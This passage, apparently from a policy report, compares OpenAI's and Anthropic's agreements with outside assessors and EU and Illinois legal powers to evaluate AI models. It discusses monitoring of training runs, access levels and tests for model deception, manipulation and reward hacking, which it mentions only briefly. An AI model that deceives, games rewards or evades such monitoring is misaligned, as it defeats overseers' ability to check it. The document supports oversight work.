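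Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. (An attestation here is a statement by the company, unlike the signed statements from an enclave's hardware.) If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If those records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo had asked for an attestation and not received one, but probably not that it concerned a monitor.

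The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer can misremember, and a formal statement commits the company to a version of events. It works well for mistakes that leave a written record but badly for informal decisions, such as a manager's remark that a failed test didn't matter, where the only evidence may be what people say. The whitelist adds to the problem, since an employee can't raise a concern through Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

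By December Apollo was publicly dissatisfied with the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". If that describes the whole pilot, Apollo will have little to say about internal use, which is the subject of the third claim. But Meinke may have meant only the work on training incentives, since Apollo's announcement also covers evaluations and internal use.

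### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks, with access to a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough. They will review selected tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly), and may use some of their own tools and tests.

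OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. That record could be one of the most useful results of the pilot, because later assessors could use it when they negotiate their own access.

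OpenAI may request redactions here too, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's tests caught 95% of the deception in a released model but only half of it in an internal one, the public report would include only the first figure. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle. Someone with authority over the company would therefore see the worse figure, but the public report is evidence only about released models.

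METR's assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and *rollouts*, the complete records of a model's attempts at a task. Within the agreed limits, it decides what to look for. This freedom can help it find rare misbehaviour that a random sample can easily miss, because it can search for suspicious patterns, study the results and search again.

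OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would include internal incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader than the summer's exercise, but the two sides were still discussing its scope in November.

Goodfire's work has a different purpose. Its researchers will use their own software to examine models from the inside and help OpenAI monitor training runs, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it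 is hard to call it an audit when the assessor is helping to build what it assesses. Of the four agreements, only this one clearly includes access to the inside of the models, so the deepest technical access has gone to the organisation that reports mainly to OpenAI.

### Short of employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to staff matters because it shows outsiders what they have overlooked.

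In October METR had said that for independent experiments on unreleased models it would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". This is a fairer standard than full access, which few employees have. An OpenAI researcher studying deception could presumably ask any colleague about an odd result, read the discussion of it and run a new experiment the same afternoon. An assessor who has to request each of these can still do good work, but mainly on problems that somebody has already thought of.

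thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and gives each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge. thezvi says that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the norms of the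 time and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee on Apollo's whitelist could reasonably conclude from them that it is safer to say less.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, links the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement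 that several AI companies signed in September. thezvi notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right that these agreements do not fulfil the pledge. They have less evidence that OpenAI has abandoned it, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the agreements, offers a way to judge the next phase. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, of model alignment, the monitoring of a company's internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. The November agreements cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none of them is mainly about permissions.

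### Anthropic's choice of evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced this in September, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic could block a report, which is a stronger power than requesting redactions.

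Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A report that made Claude look dangerous could reduce Accenture's sales. An outsider who reads a favourable report can't easily rule out that this interest influenced it, though the interest alone doesn't show that Faculty's staff would soften a finding, and Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner.

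Non-profit assessors avoid part of this problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Both still depend on the companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could choose a different assessor next time. Reuters reports that experts share this concern because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers.

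Outside assessors depend on the companies for access but have still published uncomfortable findings. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was speeding up its own research with AI, and NPR reports that the assessment led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Several assessors with different funders working at the same company would be harder to influence than one.

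### Comparing the agreements

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels for describing an evaluator's access. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and each combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

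Transluce fits AL2 well because it can read raw reasoning and has selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. Apollo and METR are also closest to AL2. Apollo's right to read code and training data brings its access to information closer to AL3, but only for the agreed claims. Goodfire seems to have AL3 access to the model, but there is no sign that it has comprehensive information about the company's practices.

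The Hugging Face inquiry doesn't fit any level. Its researchers read internal records but could not query the main model, so they had less access to the model than AL1 provides but much more information. The levels also leave out most of what Von Arx complained about, such as whitelists and Slack. Stating an embedded assessor's access to the model, to documents and to people separately would be more informative.

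RUSI's access–risk matrix adds the company's perspective by matching kinds of access with the security risks they bring, though those risks also depend on the conditions of access. An assessor who reads code on a company device in a supervised room can remember an idea but can't easily take away a million lines. The on-site rules therefore protect bulky secrets, such as weights and datasets, better than they protect a training method that fits in one sentence. OpenAI's protocols address secrets that are easy to remember by including cooling-off periods before an assessor joins a competitor. A whitelist of employees does little to protect either kind of secret if the assessor can already read the code, so OpenAI could probably relax it with only a modest loss of security.

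### Access by legal power

All these agreements depend on the companies' consent. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the provider's consent. The Office can do this if the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to establish whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also investigate *systemic risks* (large-scale risks from the most capable models) this way, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

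The procedure differs from OpenAI's pilots at almost every step:

1. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission requests access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.
3. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.
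4. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal within the company and report the refusal publicly. The Commission also chooses the experts, so the objection to Anthropic choosing Faculty does not apply. A public authority decides which questions should be answered, as with research access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

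The power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not interviews with staff or internal messages, so the Commission could get deeper access to a model than Apollo has but learn less about how the company works. The article may also be of little use for models that a company uses only internally, because the Act's duties mostly concern models placed on the EU market. The Commission would need experts to interpret what they receive, and the Hugging Face inquiry suggests that interpreting it takes more than a few days.

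An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest developers of advanced AI to commission independent audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic can now decline an audit, but developers covered by the law will not be able to. A duty to commission an audit normally leaves the company to find and pay the auditor, as it does for its financial accounts. How much the audits reveal will then depend on whether the auditor can insist on seeing a document or speaking to an employee when the company objects.
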